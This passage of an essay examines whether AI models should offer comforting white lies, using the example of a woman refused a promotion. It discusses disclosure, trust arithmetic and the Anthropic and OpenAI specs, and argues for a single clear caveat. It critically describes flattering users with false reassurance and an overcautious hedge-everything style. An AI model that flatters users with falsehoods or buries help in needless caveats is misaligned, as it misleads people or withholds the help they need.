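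The budget reply needs a disclosure because the model has no information about whether there was a cut. When the colleague suggested this frame, the woman had some reason to think a cut more likely, since he might have heard something at work. The model's suggestion gives her almost no reason to, but she may not realise that at one in the morning, especially if the reply is fluent and explains how companies plan their spending. The reply's first sentence prevents that misunderstanding. A vaguer phrase such as "there could be many reasons" would work less well, because people often say it when they know the reason and are being tactful.

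How the model should mention the praised projects depends largely on what it has read. If the woman has pasted in the whole review and it ends "I do not recommend promotion at this stage", quoting only the praise would badly mislead her, and the model would have no excuse, since it had the full text. If she has mentioned the review only in passing, the model should say "from what you've told me", since she may have left something out.

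A model with a memory of past conversations may bring up the woman's evenings when she has forgotten mentioning them months ago, a problem her sister doesn't have. According to Infobae, OpenAI's new Spec covers a similar case, in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Asking the woman whether anything has changed also keeps the model from telling her what she values. If she never mentioned her evenings, the model should ask what she would have lost by getting the post, and let her find her own consolation.

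If a model suggests that a woman think of her career as a novel, it doesn't need to say that it doesn't believe this, because nobody could mistake the comparison for a factual claim. The model should still leave out lines like "The best chapters are still to come", which she could take as a prediction about her career.

If she asks "Do you actually think it was the budget?", she is no longer doing the exercise and wants a sincere answer. The model should give one, such as "Probably not, given that they criticised your project, but I don't have much to go on." Replying that it might help to believe so would dodge the question, and Anthropic counts dodging a question to placate someone as a breach of honesty.

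### Why a model might need stricter rules than a friend

Anthropic gives several reasons for holding Claude to a higher standard than people. Claude talks to so many people that it could influence what they believe much more than any individual could. People also increasingly need to rely on what models tell them. Finally, Claude is in what Anthropic calls an "unusually repeated game", so a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in many later ones.

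A large number of users justifies stricter rules only if it changes something besides the total amount of comfort and harm. Suppose a model tells a million people that they were refused because of a budget cut, and this is true for 200,000 of them. The model has misinformed 800,000 people, but it has also comforted a million. If the comfort outweighs the harm for one person on average, it does so for a million too.

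Trust is the best candidate. Suppose that, to be kind, a model praises 95% of good work and 90% of poor work. If the woman thinks there is an even chance that her work was good, the model's praise should raise her credence only from 0.50 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. If a stricter model praises 90% of good work and 20% of poor work, its praise should raise her credence to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20), or about 0.82. The first model's kind lies about poor work make its praise almost worthless to people who did good work.

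This happens with friends as well, but few people know a given friend's habits, and those habits vary from one friend to another. If the woman's sister flatters her, she can ask her mentor instead. But millions of people ask the same few models, and developers publish the rules their models are supposed to follow. If those rules permitted white lies, every user would have reason to discount the model's reassurances.

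A friend can also judge better than a model when a white lie will do no harm. He can see the woman's face, knows whether she has another job offer, and can correct himself next week if she starts to rely on what he said. A model often has none of this information, and she may never write to it again.

### When caveats get in the way

The opposing worry is that strict honesty makes a model useless as a comforter. A person who can't sleep wants a short, warm reply, and a reply that qualifies every sentence may seem evasive or cold. Repeated caveats could also do harm. Telling the woman "It was probably the budget, though your work may have been the problem" would remind her of the thought she is trying to leave alone. Anthropic shares this worry in general terms and says it does not want Claude to help in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way".

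Trials of openly labelled placebos suggest that one clear disclosure need not remove a benefit. The researchers did not repeat the disclosure each time someone took a pill, so the trials are poor evidence about a model that adds a warning to every message.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec advises models to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, which is a better rule than always or never expressing it. The two decisions in the woman's case show how this works. Sending a friendly email has positive expected value if her credence in the budget explanation is above 10/110, or about 0.09. Turning down the other job is worthwhile only if her credence is above 50/150, or about 0.33. At 0.2, she should send the email and keep the job offer open. If a careless reply raised her credence to 0.4, she would still send the email but would also turn down the other job.

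The model can therefore say once, when it suggests the frame, that it doesn't know the real reason. After that it can help her with the email on the assumption that money was the obstacle, without repeating the warning in every draft. It should remind her that the reason is unknown if she writes "Since it was only the budget, I'll tell the other company no", or if she starts to tell other people about the cut as a fact.

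Honesty probably leaves a few people worse off, because they would sleep better after a confident falsehood than after any honest reply and would never act on it. A friend who knew one of them well might be right to risk telling them one. But a model usually can't tell who these people are. Someone who might act on the falsehood, such as a woman deciding whether to accept a job offer, may write exactly the same first message.

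Nobody knows how large the losses are. Researchers could find out by giving people the same frame with no disclosure, one disclosure at the start, or a disclosure in every message, and measuring their mood, how strongly they believe the frame, and a decision that depends on that belief. If a single disclosure reduces comfort only slightly and prevents most of the bad decisions, developers would have no good reason to permit the white lie. If it removes much of the comfort, they should have their models rely more on frames that need little or no disclosure, such as the novel and the free evenings.
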